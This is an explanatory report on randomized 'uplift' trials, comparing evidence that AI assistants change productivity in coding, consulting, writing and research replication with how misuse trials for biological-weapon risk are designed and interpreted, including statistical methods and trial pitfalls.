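# Human uplift trials: comparing evidence that AI helps useful work with evidence that it helps biological misuse

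## What is an uplift trial, and why compare the useful kind with the dangerous kind?

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give the system to some participants, withhold it from others, set both groups the same task and compare how well they do. This method is called a randomized controlled trial (RCT). Medical researchers developed it to test treatments, and economists and other social scientists later adopted it. In the last few years researchers have used it to study how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, affect programmers, lawyers, customer-service staff and academics. They have also used it to test whether the models help people with tasks that resemble steps towards a biological weapon.

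Both kinds of trial help people decide how to use or restrict an AI system, one by measuring how much it speeds up research and the other by measuring how much it would help a would-be attacker. The same skill may produce both effects, since a model that can explain to a student why an experiment failed may be able to explain it to an attacker too. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, commits to publishing reports on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. That is hard to judge if only one side has been measured, or if the two have been measured on different scales.

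In a productivity trial, participants do ordinary useful work, such as coding, consulting or research. In a misuse trial, they do a task that stands in for part of the work of making a biological weapon, because nobody can ethically ask them to make a real one. Misuse trials include planning trials, in which participants produce only a written plan, protocol or answer, and wet-lab trials, in which they do physical laboratory work.

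The field is small, and its published record is incomplete. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run such studies or were running them, and discussed 16 studies with them. Six of the studies focused mainly on biology, and seven dealt in some way with worst-case misuse. Three were never going to be published, for proprietary or security reasons.

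### How a trial works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps science graduates solve a laboratory problem. They recruit 200 graduates and randomly assign each one to either the AI arm, which may use the chatbot, or the control arm, which may not.

Ideally, researchers would observe the same person at the same moment both with the chatbot and without it. They can only observe one of these, and the other is the counterfactual, or what would have happened otherwise. Random assignment provides a substitute for the counterfactual. Clever, diligent and experienced people are as likely to land in one group as in the other, so the groups are similar on average, and any gap in results beyond what chance would produce comes from access to the chatbot. Comparing people who use AI at work with people who don't can mislead, because the keen adopters may have been better at the job to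 begin with.

Uplift cannot be measured without a comparison group. Before the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) worked with the security firm Trail of Bits to assess whether language models could help a novice carry out a cyber-attack. Experts broke an attack into tasks and scored the models on each against the performance of experts. The institute acknowledged that nobody tried the tasks without a model. Such an exercise can identify where a model seems likely to help, but it cannot measure how much.

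A trial's result depends on what the control arm may use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI companies' chemical and biological tests, says the usual control arm in safety trials has basic internet access and no AI (an internet-only control). This comparison suits safety teams because it measures how much the model adds to what an attacker could already find with a search engine. The same model would probably look far more helpful against a control arm with neither internet nor AI, and less helpful against one with last year's model.

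Before the trial starts, the researchers write down what counts as success and how they will analyse the results, ideally in a public registry. This stops them from choosing whichever outcome looks best afterwards. A study that compares its two arms on 12 outcomes in each of 4 subgroups makes 48 comparisons. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate, two or three of these would show an apparent effect on average, even if the chatbot had none.

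At the end, researchers compare all participants by the arm they were assigned to, even if some people in the AI arm never opened the chatbot. This is called intention-to-treat analysis. The people who opened the chatbot may also be the ones who try harder, so dropping the rest could upset the balance that random assignment created. The main result is therefore the effect of *offering* access. Researchers can estimate the effect on actual users separately. If the offer raises success by 10 points, half the group takes it up, and the offer does nothing for the rest, the gain among users is 10 divided by 0.5, or 20 points.

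It is also hard to keep the control group in an AI trial from using AI. Patients in a drug trial normally can't buy the experimental drug themselves, but participants in an AI trial can open a chatbot on their phones. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that control participants may use commercial AI tools after hours, especially if the trial pays bonuses for good results. If AI helps, this cheating makes the trial underestimate how much.

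### Assigning people or assigning tasks

In the example above, the computer randomly assigns people, and each graduate works under one condition throughout. Researchers can also randomly assign tasks. For example, 20 programmers might each bring ten jobs, with a random draw deciding whether AI is allowed for each job. Researchers can then compare each programmer's jobs with and without AI allowed, which removes much of the noise from differences in skill, and the small group yields 200 data points.

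Two hundred jobs done by 20 programmers still don't amount to 200 independent people. If those programmers are unusual, adding more jobs won't fix the problem. Assigning tasks also lets one condition affect the other, because something a programmer learns from the chatbot on Monday can help with Tuesday's job, when the chatbot is forbidden. The design suits work that comes in many separate pieces. When a beginner attempts one long laboratory procedure over several weeks, it makes more sense to assign the person. Where participants share an office and talk, researchers may have to assign whole teams.

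### Reading the numbers

In the earlier example of 200 graduates, 100 in each arm, suppose 10 succeed without AI and 20 succeed with it. The base rate is the success rate in the control arm, here 10%.

The simplest measure is the difference in percentage points, which here is 20% minus 10%, or 10 points. The risk ratio divides one rate by the other, 20% by 10%, and gives 2. ("Risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is often illness or death.) The odds ratio compares odds, meaning successes divided by failures. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, with AI and 10 to 90, or 0.111, without it, so the odds ratio is 2.25. People with AI were still only twice as likely to succeed, not 2.25 times as likely. The three measures behave differently as the base rate changes, which becomes a problem when comparing trials.

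Many productivity trials measure speed, and the natural measure for these is the time ratio. This is the time a job takes with AI divided by the time it takes without AI. A job that takes 100 minutes without AI and 80 with it has a time ratio of 0.8. A ratio above 1 means AI slowed the work. A ratio of 0.8 means 20% less time per job, or 25% more jobs per hour, so two people can correctly report different percentages for the same result.

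None of these figures is exact, because another 200 graduates would have given a somewhat different answer. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of the trial, 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect. For the difference between two success rates, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is approximately

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) = 0.05,

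or 5 points, and the interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.2 to 19.8 points. The chatbot might do next to nothing, or it might nearly triple the success rate. With 50 people in each arm and the same success rates, the interval stretches from about −4 to 24 points. That range includes zero, and it is easy to misread such a result as evidence that AI makes no difference. It includes a gain of 20 points as well.

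Power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. If AI raises success from 10% to 20%, a trial with 100 people per arm has roughly 50% power at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Reaching 80% power, a common target, takes about 200 people per arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new claims, at which 80% power takes about 340 people per arm.

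The median study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants. Split evenly, a trial of that size would have about 30% power to detect the doubling in this example. Trials that record a score or a time, and trials that assign tasks, can achieve more power with the same number of people, so this figure may not apply to a particular study. But it shows why readers should always check the sample size when a study reports "no significant effect".

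### The trouble with the word "uplift"

People who run these trials do not agree on what "uplift" means. Paskov, Wei and several of their co-authors work at RAND, an American research organization. They define a human uplift study as one that measures how much AI access changes performance on any task, compared with a counterfactual. An earlier RAND paper, from 2025, likewise counted any increase in human performance as uplift. The AI Safety Institute used a narrower definition, which excludes coding trials. It defined its "human uplift evaluations" as assessments of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks in real life, compared with existing tools such as internet search.

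Anthropic tends to use the word in the same way. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the report on testing that a company publishes with a model), it refers to the model's "uplift of threat actors" and considers this uplift limited for those who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons. This is a company's judgement about risk rather than the difference between two arms of a trial. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has used it to mean the improvement of one model over another. In data science, "uplift modelling" is a technique for working out which individuals will respond most to a treatment.

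*Principles and Guidelines* avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word presumes improvement. AI can leave performance unchanged or make it worse, and a researcher who expects a gain may design and report the study accordingly. The paper prefers "treatment effect", which is neutral, and asks researchers to specify which system affected which outcome, for whom and compared with what. Paskov and colleagues agree that "uplift" is "a misnomer" but keep it because it is now the standard term in policy discussions. Keeping it seems practical, provided it means the *change* in performance that access to AI causes, including no change or a loss.

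*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes uplift as too poorly defined to measure easily, partly because the right measure depends on the attacker one has in mind. For a low-skilled person acting alone, uplift might mean getting through a procedure with limited equipment and supplies. The paper recommends measuring success separately at key points in the procedure, rather than relying on a single yes-or-no test, and giving as much weight to close observation of how participants use the AI as to the numbers. This is good advice for researchers who want to know why a model helped, but measuring more outcomes also produces more false alarms unless they say beforehand which result counts most.

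### The thresholds that misuse trials inform

Misuse trials usually inform decisions about safeguards, and two of Anthropic's capability thresholds come up repeatedly in those decisions. CB-1 covers AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then deploy, known kinds of chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers systems that can replace the scarce, world-leading expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

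Both claims depend on what would happen without the model, so trials on people can provide evidence about them. CB-1 is much easier to test. Researchers can recruit a hundred science graduates, but they can hardly recruit a hundred teams with millions of dollars each, and Anthropic puts the number of relevant specialists in the hundreds worldwide. The baseline also differs. For novel weapons, Anthropic's example of the world without the model is one with access only to the best AI models of 2023, which is not quite the same as an internet-only control.

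Anthropic (2026) also revised the wording of its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, so evidence from before then bears on a slightly different question. Neither threshold contains a number, so "significantly help" could mean a risk ratio of 1.5 or of 5. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

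## What have randomized trials found about AI help with coding?

Programming suits randomized trials because the work comes in separate tasks, software records when each task starts and finishes, and automatic tests can check whether the code runs. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers 14 studies of AI's effect on programmers' productivity, ten of them randomized. Among the best-known trials, AI cut the time for a task by more than half in one and increased it by about a fifth in another.

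### Early trials found gains

In May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT's release, researchers from Microsoft, GitHub and MIT tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial, which the researchers believed was the first controlled experiment on AI and productivity in professional software development. Most of the researchers worked for companies with a stake in the result, since GitHub sells Copilot and Microsoft owns GitHub.

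They hired 95 freelance programmers, gave Copilot to 45 of them at random, and asked everyone to write a toy web server in JavaScript. The other 50 were an internet-only control group, who could search the web and use Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The job was finished when the code passed 12 automatic tests, which participants could read in advance. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

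Programmers who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a saving of 56% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). Only 35 people in each arm completed the task and the survey, and comparing just the finishers loses some of the balance that random assignment creates. Even a 21% saving would be useful. Less experienced programmers appeared to gain more.

The next three trials took place at Microsoft, Accenture and a large American electronics manufacturer, which ran them in 2022 and 2023 to decide how widely to adopt Copilot. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results. Microsoft enrolled 1,746 developers, Accenture 320 and the manufacturer 3,054. Microsoft and Accenture withheld Copilot from a control group for several months. The manufacturer gave it to everyone but randomized the dates, so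 that some teams got it up to six weeks before others.

Cui and colleagues counted pull requests rather than timing a set task. A pull request is a proposal to add finished code to a project, usually after a colleague has reviewed it. In the combined data on 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 points (a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%). This estimate applies to developers who actually used the tool, not to everyone offered it.

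The interval is wide for a sample of nearly 5,000 people, partly because output varied so much. In the Microsoft data, 63% of individual developers' weeks had no completed pull requests. Low take-up also made the estimate less precise. Two weeks into the Microsoft trial, only 8.5% of the developers with access had signed up. Reminders in February 2023 raised that to 42.5% within two weeks, but Microsoft ended the trial in April, earlier than planned, because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted them too. Cui and colleagues also cut the Microsoft sample to 1,521, mostly by removing people who turned out not to be software developers.

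According to MIT Sloan, the gain was larger for recent hires and junior staff, whose output rose by 27% to 39%, than for senior developers, whose output rose by 8% to 13%. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes another company trial, in which developers with AI were estimated to be about 21% faster. By early 2025, the published evidence pointed fairly consistently to a gain.

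### METR's trial of experienced developers

METR, a research organization that evaluates what AI systems can do, questioned how widely these results apply. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a simple web server is unlike most programming work and probably similar to much of the code the models were trained on. Pull request counts can also mislead, because AI may lead developers to split the same work into more pull requests.

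METR therefore recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. On average, they had worked on their project's repository (its collection of code) for five years, and the repositories contained 1.1 million lines. Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each job would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that job. Because the flip came last, developers couldn't define a job differently depending on whether AI was allowed.

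On jobs where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were then among the leading models. On the other jobs, they could use search engines but no generative AI. METR paid developers $150 an hour, and they usually recorded their screens and reported their own times, including time spent on changes after review.

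They completed 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε,

where T is the time a job took, AI is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is whatever the rest leaves unexplained. The time ratio is e^β. Including the forecast takes out much of the variation due to some jobs being bigger than others. This mattered in practice, because the AI-allowed jobs happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts. A plain comparison of average times has AI-allowed jobs taking 34% longer. After the correction, the figure is 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

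METR still found a slowdown in most of the checks it tried. The slowdown was about the same whether measured from screen recordings or self-reported times. Dropping each developer's first eight AI-allowed jobs, in case developers were still learning the tools, made little difference. Developers broke the rules in only 3 of the 54 recordings of AI-forbidden jobs that METR examined. Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

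A bigger worry is that the study had only 16 developers, and as with the 20 programmers in the earlier example, having 246 jobs doesn't make up for that. When Becker and colleagues allowed for chance variation in which developers took part as well as in which jobs they did, the interval widened somewhat, and its lower end was already only 2%. The result is good evidence that AI slowed these 16 people down, but weaker evidence about experienced open-source developers in general. METR says the result doesn't show that AI fails to speed up most programmers.

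METR examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five of them:

- developers expected too much of AI and so used it when it didn't help
- they knew their code very well already
- the repositories were large and complicated
- the AI's suggestions were often unusable
- the models lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors carry in their heads

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions from Cursor, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to clean up AI code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the changes away and doing the job by hand.

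These explanations come from small subsets of the data, where one developer can change the result. The paper originally reported only one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who worked roughly 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might help. Then another developer, who had been slower with AI, wrote to say they had misreported their experience and also belonged in that group. Adding them moved the group's estimated speedup to roughly zero.

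### Feeling faster

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24% on average. Afterward, they estimated that it had saved them 20%. The measured effect was a 19% increase, about 40 percentage points from their later estimate. METR also gave a detailed description of the trial to 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted even larger savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

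The developers' forecasts of how long a job would take correlated reasonably well with the actual time (about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match). AI didn't slow them down on the jobs where they expected it to help most. They therefore had some sense of which jobs suited AI, even though they thought it sped them up overall when it slowed them down. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could make the time seem shorter, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended.

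People don't always overestimate how much AI helps them. In the Copilot experiment, participants guessed that the tool had raised their productivity by 35%, and Peng and colleagues compared this with a measured time saving of 56%. So subtracting a standard amount from self-reported gains isn't a safe way to correct them.

This is a problem because people now report very large speedups in surveys. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI. That would be a time ratio of 0.33, a larger speedup than the 0.44 that Peng and colleagues measured on a toy task. METR also asked how much more *value* people produced, since AI makes it easy to do things that otherwise wouldn't be worth the time, such as building an interactive dashboard for a minor dataset. Median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times,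 depending on the wording.

METR is cautious about these answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported smaller gains in value than any other subgroup. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both were overstating their gains. But survey respondents were using much better AI than developers in most of the trials had, so some of the difference may be real.

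### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. They completed more than 800 tasks under much the same rules, though METR now paid $50 an hour instead of $150. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

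Both intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR also regards the estimates as unreliable, because by late 2025 many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. If those who refused were the people who gained most from AI, the trial underestimates the speedup for developers as a whole. Earlier, one developer from the first trial had said they probably wouldn't join another because they didn't want to work without AI, and in 2023 Microsoft's control group had asked for Copilot. Any trial that withholds AI from people who rely on it, including a misuse trial, can have the same problem.

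Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had chosen not to submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without, for fear of being randomly assigned to work without it.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time on five and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds three of the tasks where AI helps, the trial includes only seven tasks, and the measured saving drops to 14%. The random assignment is still sound, but the result covers only the tasks that the developer submitted.

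Some developers left submitted tasks unfinished when AI was forbidden, and one finished none of their AI-forbidden tasks. If developers gave up on the slowest tasks, those left in the control arm were unusually quick, which would also make AI look less helpful than it was.

Time per task was also becoming harder to define. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many developers now work on several tasks at once using AI agents, programs that carry out a coding job over many steps with little supervision. Suppose a developer switches between two agents and finishes two jobs in an hour, when each would have taken an hour by hand. The developer has done two hours' work in one. But if they log an hour for each job, the time ratio is 1, which shows no gain. If they log only the minutes they spent paying attention to each job, the figure depends on how well they can recall how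 they divided the hour.

A few of METR's other concerns could mean that the estimates overstate AI's benefit, or could bias them in either direction. Some developers chose kinds of work that suited agents, so the time saved may exceed the value gained. Others said that the quality of the finished code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between the two conditions. METR judged these problems less severe. It thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on the speedup and that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

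The blogger TFD used METR's published data to try to estimate how much the missing developers and tasks might matter. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), TFD estimated a time saving of 6% across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Estimates for individual developers went up to 25%. When TFD assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data, the estimated overall saving rose to about 20%.

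The exercise supports METR's suspicion that developers withheld tasks where AI helps more, but it can't establish the size of the effect. TFD gives no confidence intervals and says that the one-hour cut-off was chosen partly because it produced a bigger difference. Data on the tasks that developers submitted also can't show what would have happened on a 20-hour job that they withheld.

METR is considering several new designs. Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the rules. Giving everyone a fixed task would stop developers from withholding their own tasks, but would lose the realism that made METR's first trial valuable. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also reduce withholding, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would sign up, and the trial would have less statistical power.

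### Learning an unfamiliar tool

One of METR's explanations for the slowdown was that the developers knew the code well, so AI might help more with unfamiliar code. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested something close to this at Anthropic in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 programmers who regularly used Python up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

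The assistant could write complete, correct code for both tasks on request, but the group that had it was not significantly faster. Some participants asked it as many as 15 questions or spent more than 30% of their time writing to it. A trial of this size has 80% power only for differences of at least about 0.8 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a moderate time saving. But a model's ability to do a task alone is a poor guide to how much time people will save by using it. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) contrasts the trial with the company's earlier estimate, from an observational study of Claude conversations, that AI can speed up some tasks by 80%.

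Quiz scores were 17% lower in the AI arm, a statistically significant difference. Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the coding entirely finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%, while others who had the assistant write the code and then worked to understand it took 24 minutes and scored 86%. The groups were small, and participants chose their own approach, so the difference may partly reflect who was keener to learn.

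### Why the results differ

| Trial | AI tools | People and work | Result with AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 | 95 freelancers, one toy web server | 56% less time (21% to 89% less) |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, 2022–23 | 4,867 company developers, normal work | 26% more pull requests (6% to 46% more) |
| Becker and colleagues | Mainly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | 16 developers, 246 tasks in their own repositories | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
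| METR, returning developers | Tools of late 2025, including agents | 10 developers, their own projects | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| METR, new developers | Tools of late 2025, including agents | 47 developers, their own projects | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| Shen and Tamkin | GPT-4o chat assistant | 52 programmers, two tasks in a new library | No significant time saving; quiz scores 17% lower |

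An average across such different trials wouldn't mean much. Familiarity with the work probably explains some of the difference in their results. Junior staff gained more than senior staff in the company experiments, and AI slowed METR's developers most on the kinds of task they knew best. Someone who already knows which line to change gains little from a suggestion and still has to read it. The trial by Shen and Tamkin fits this explanation less well, because its participants were new to the library and still saved no measurable time. However, they had a reason to slow down and learn, because they would be quizzed afterward.

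The tasks were also very different. The toy web server was self-contained and came with tests that participants could use to check when they had finished. METR's tasks took two hours on average, in projects with a million lines of code and demanding reviewers. In such projects, developers may have to fix code that passes its tests because it is in the wrong place, breaks the project's conventions or lacks documentation. Pay may also have affected the results, because Peng and colleagues rewarded speed while METR paid by the hour.

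The choice of outcome could even change whether AI appears to help or hinder. In METR's first trial, developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, but wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast size of the job. Although the increase in code was not statistically significant, a researcher who counted lines of code would have seen signs of a productivity gain where METR recorded a slowdown. Pull requests are a better measure than lines of code because a colleague usually reviews them, but counting them still doesn't hold the amount of work fixed.

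Better models can't explain all the differences among these trials' results, because the oldest tool in the table produced the largest gain, though they may explain the change between METR's two trials. The first estimated that developers took 19% more time with AI, and the second estimated that returning developers took 18% less. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that chance alone would produce a swing that large about one time in 40. But between the trials, METR also cut the pay by two-thirds, six of the original developers dropped out, and the rest became choosier about which tasks they submitted.

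## What have they found about consulting, writing and scientific work?

Trials of consulting, writing and science usually rely on people to grade the work, because there are no automatic tests for a marketing plan or a research idea as there are for code. Grades can go up while the work gets worse, as happened in the best-known consulting experiment.

### Consultants with GPT-4

In 2023, academics from Harvard Business School and other universities worked with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, to test how OpenAI's GPT-4 affected 758 BCG consultants. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) published the first results that September in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, and a journal version followed in 2026. GPT-4 was the most capable model available at the time and is now several generations old, but the experiment still shows how skilled people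 behave with an assistant that is good at some of their work and bad at the rest. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven line between the tasks the assistant does well and those it does badly. Tasks that look equally hard to a consultant may fall on opposite sides of it.

The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to one of two kinds of task. After a warm-up task without AI, they assigned each consultant, again at random, to one of three arms: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 plus a short training in how to write prompts. BCG gave them a reason to try hard, because the bottom 5% of performers lost a form of recognition that counts towards annual bonuses.

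For the first task, 385 consultants planned a new shoe by answering up to 18 questions, from listing ideas for a neglected sport to drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work well. The other 373 received a spreadsheet and interview notes, and had to recommend the brand with the most potential for growth. This task had a right answer. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the conclusion. The paper, as quoted by MIT Sloan, describes the task as "designed so that GPT-4 would make an error when conducting the analysis".

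| Measure (average) | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: quality, graded 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe task: questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe task: minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence, graded 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

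On the shoe task, AI improved everything the researchers measured. People with AI took about 0.75 times as long as people without it, and the quality of their answers was 30% to 34% higher. Business students graded the answers without knowing which came from people with AI. Design students with footwear experience later graded the same answers and found a slightly larger gain. But when designers scored each shoe idea separately for creativity, the gain was only 12% to 14%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fuller, better-presented answers, though *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports that better spelling and grammar do not explain it.

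On the brand case, 65% of consultants with AI got the right answer, compared with 84% of those without it. That is a drop of 19 percentage points, so they were 23% less likely to be correct (risk ratio 0.77), although the paper's abstract incorrectly gives this as 19% less likely. Consultants with the extra training did worst, but the gap between the two AI arms could be chance (p = 0.08).

The AI arms were wrong more often, but separate graders who did not know the right answer rated their recommendations as more coherent and persuasive. This was true even among consultants whose recommendation was wrong.

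The researchers chose this single task because GPT-4 would do poorly on it. The result is good evidence that AI can make experts less accurate at their own job, but it doesn't show how often that happens in everyday work. A newer model might well solve the same case.

Consultants in the bottom half on the warm-up task gained more from GPT-4 on the shoe task than those in the top half, who also benefited. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result because it comes from comparing the scores of consultants who had AI with their own warm-up scores. People who score badly partly through bad luck tend to do better next time, with or without AI. It would be safer to compare them with consultants in the control arm who had the same warm-up scores.

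### Writing and product development

Noy and Zhang (2023) studied simpler work in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks suited to their occupations, such as press releases and brief reports, and randomly offered half of them ChatGPT. The group offered ChatGPT took 40% less time (a time ratio of 0.6), and graders scored its work 18% higher. Weaker writers gained more than stronger ones.

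In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI, on product problems from their own parts of the business. Graders rated solutions from pairs without AI 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) higher than those from people working alone without AI. The gain was 0.37 for people working alone with AI and 0.39 for pairs with AI. AI also cut the time spent by about 16% for individuals and 13% for pairs. By the graders' ratings, one person with AI therefore did roughly as well as two people without it, but it is not known how the products would have sold.

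### Checking published research

There is much less randomized evidence about scientific work. The main trials used models available in 2024, and each covers a small part of what scientists do.

Scientific work includes checking other people's results. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven one-day events called the AI Replication Games, held between February and November 2024. The organizers randomly grouped 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, into 103 small teams, then randomly assigned each team to one of three arms. Human-only teams could use no AI, AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked, and AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the article, data or code themselves.

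Each team had seven hours to work on a published social science study. The team first tried to reproduce selected results by running the original code on the original data. Then it looked for coding errors and proposed two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a finding depends on a questionable choice. A "major" error was one that could in principle affect the study's claims.

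| Outcome | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found, per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found, per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Comparing the first two arms shows the uplift from having ChatGPT available. AI could hardly improve the reproduction success rate, because nearly all the teams without it succeeded. The 95% interval for the difference in that rate, calculated roughly from the team counts, runs from 15 percentage points worse with AI to 10 points better.

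More worryingly, AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as human-only teams, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.006). They found more minor errors, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Perhaps they trusted ChatGPT to find problems that it missed, as the BCG consultants may have done. However, the games used only 12 studies, and human-only teams working in Stata, a statistics program, found significantly more major errors than every other group, so the human-only teams' advantage may come from a few particular papers.

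In focus groups held in 2025, AI-assisted participants said ChatGPT had sped up their work, even though they already knew the trial's main results. The recorded times showed no significant difference between them and human-only teams. Developers in METR's study had similarly misjudged their own speed.

ChatGPT also changed during the trial, going through six versions between the training for the first event and the last event. Paskov and colleagues consider this a problem specific to trials of language models, because a drug normally stays the same throughout a trial. Brodeur and colleagues saw little improvement in the AI-led teams over the year, though the gap in reproduction rates had narrowed slightly by the final event.

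The 37% figure is probably out of date. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) compared an AI system with a human team that spent about 45 hours reproducing an article from 1996. The system did about as well overall. It was better on the table with the article's central finding and slightly worse on some demographic variables. The comparison covered only one article and had no random assignment. The result suggests that newer systems can do more of the checking alone, but a scientist who works alongside one could still miss errors they would have caught without it.

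### Feedback for peer reviewers

A much larger trial took place at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI research conference. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that comments on peer reviews. The system read each paper and its review, and looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system posted private suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore.

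Thakkar and colleagues randomly split the submissions into three groups, in which all, a random half or none of the reviews would be eligible for AI feedback. This put 22,467 reviews in the AI arm and 22,364 in the control arm. Because they did not randomize reviewers, the same person could have a review in each arm and apply what they learned from the feedback to the control review, which would make the measured effect too small. Some control reviews probably also had AI help, since an earlier estimate was that 10.6% of ICLR reviewers used language models in 2024.

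Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their review, compared with 9% in the control arm. Reviews grew by an average of 21 words in the AI arm and 7 in the control arm, so being eligible for feedback added an average of 14 words. The paper's abstract instead highlights an 80-word increase among reviewers who revised after receiving feedback, but those reviewers chose to revise and may have been more diligent to begin with.

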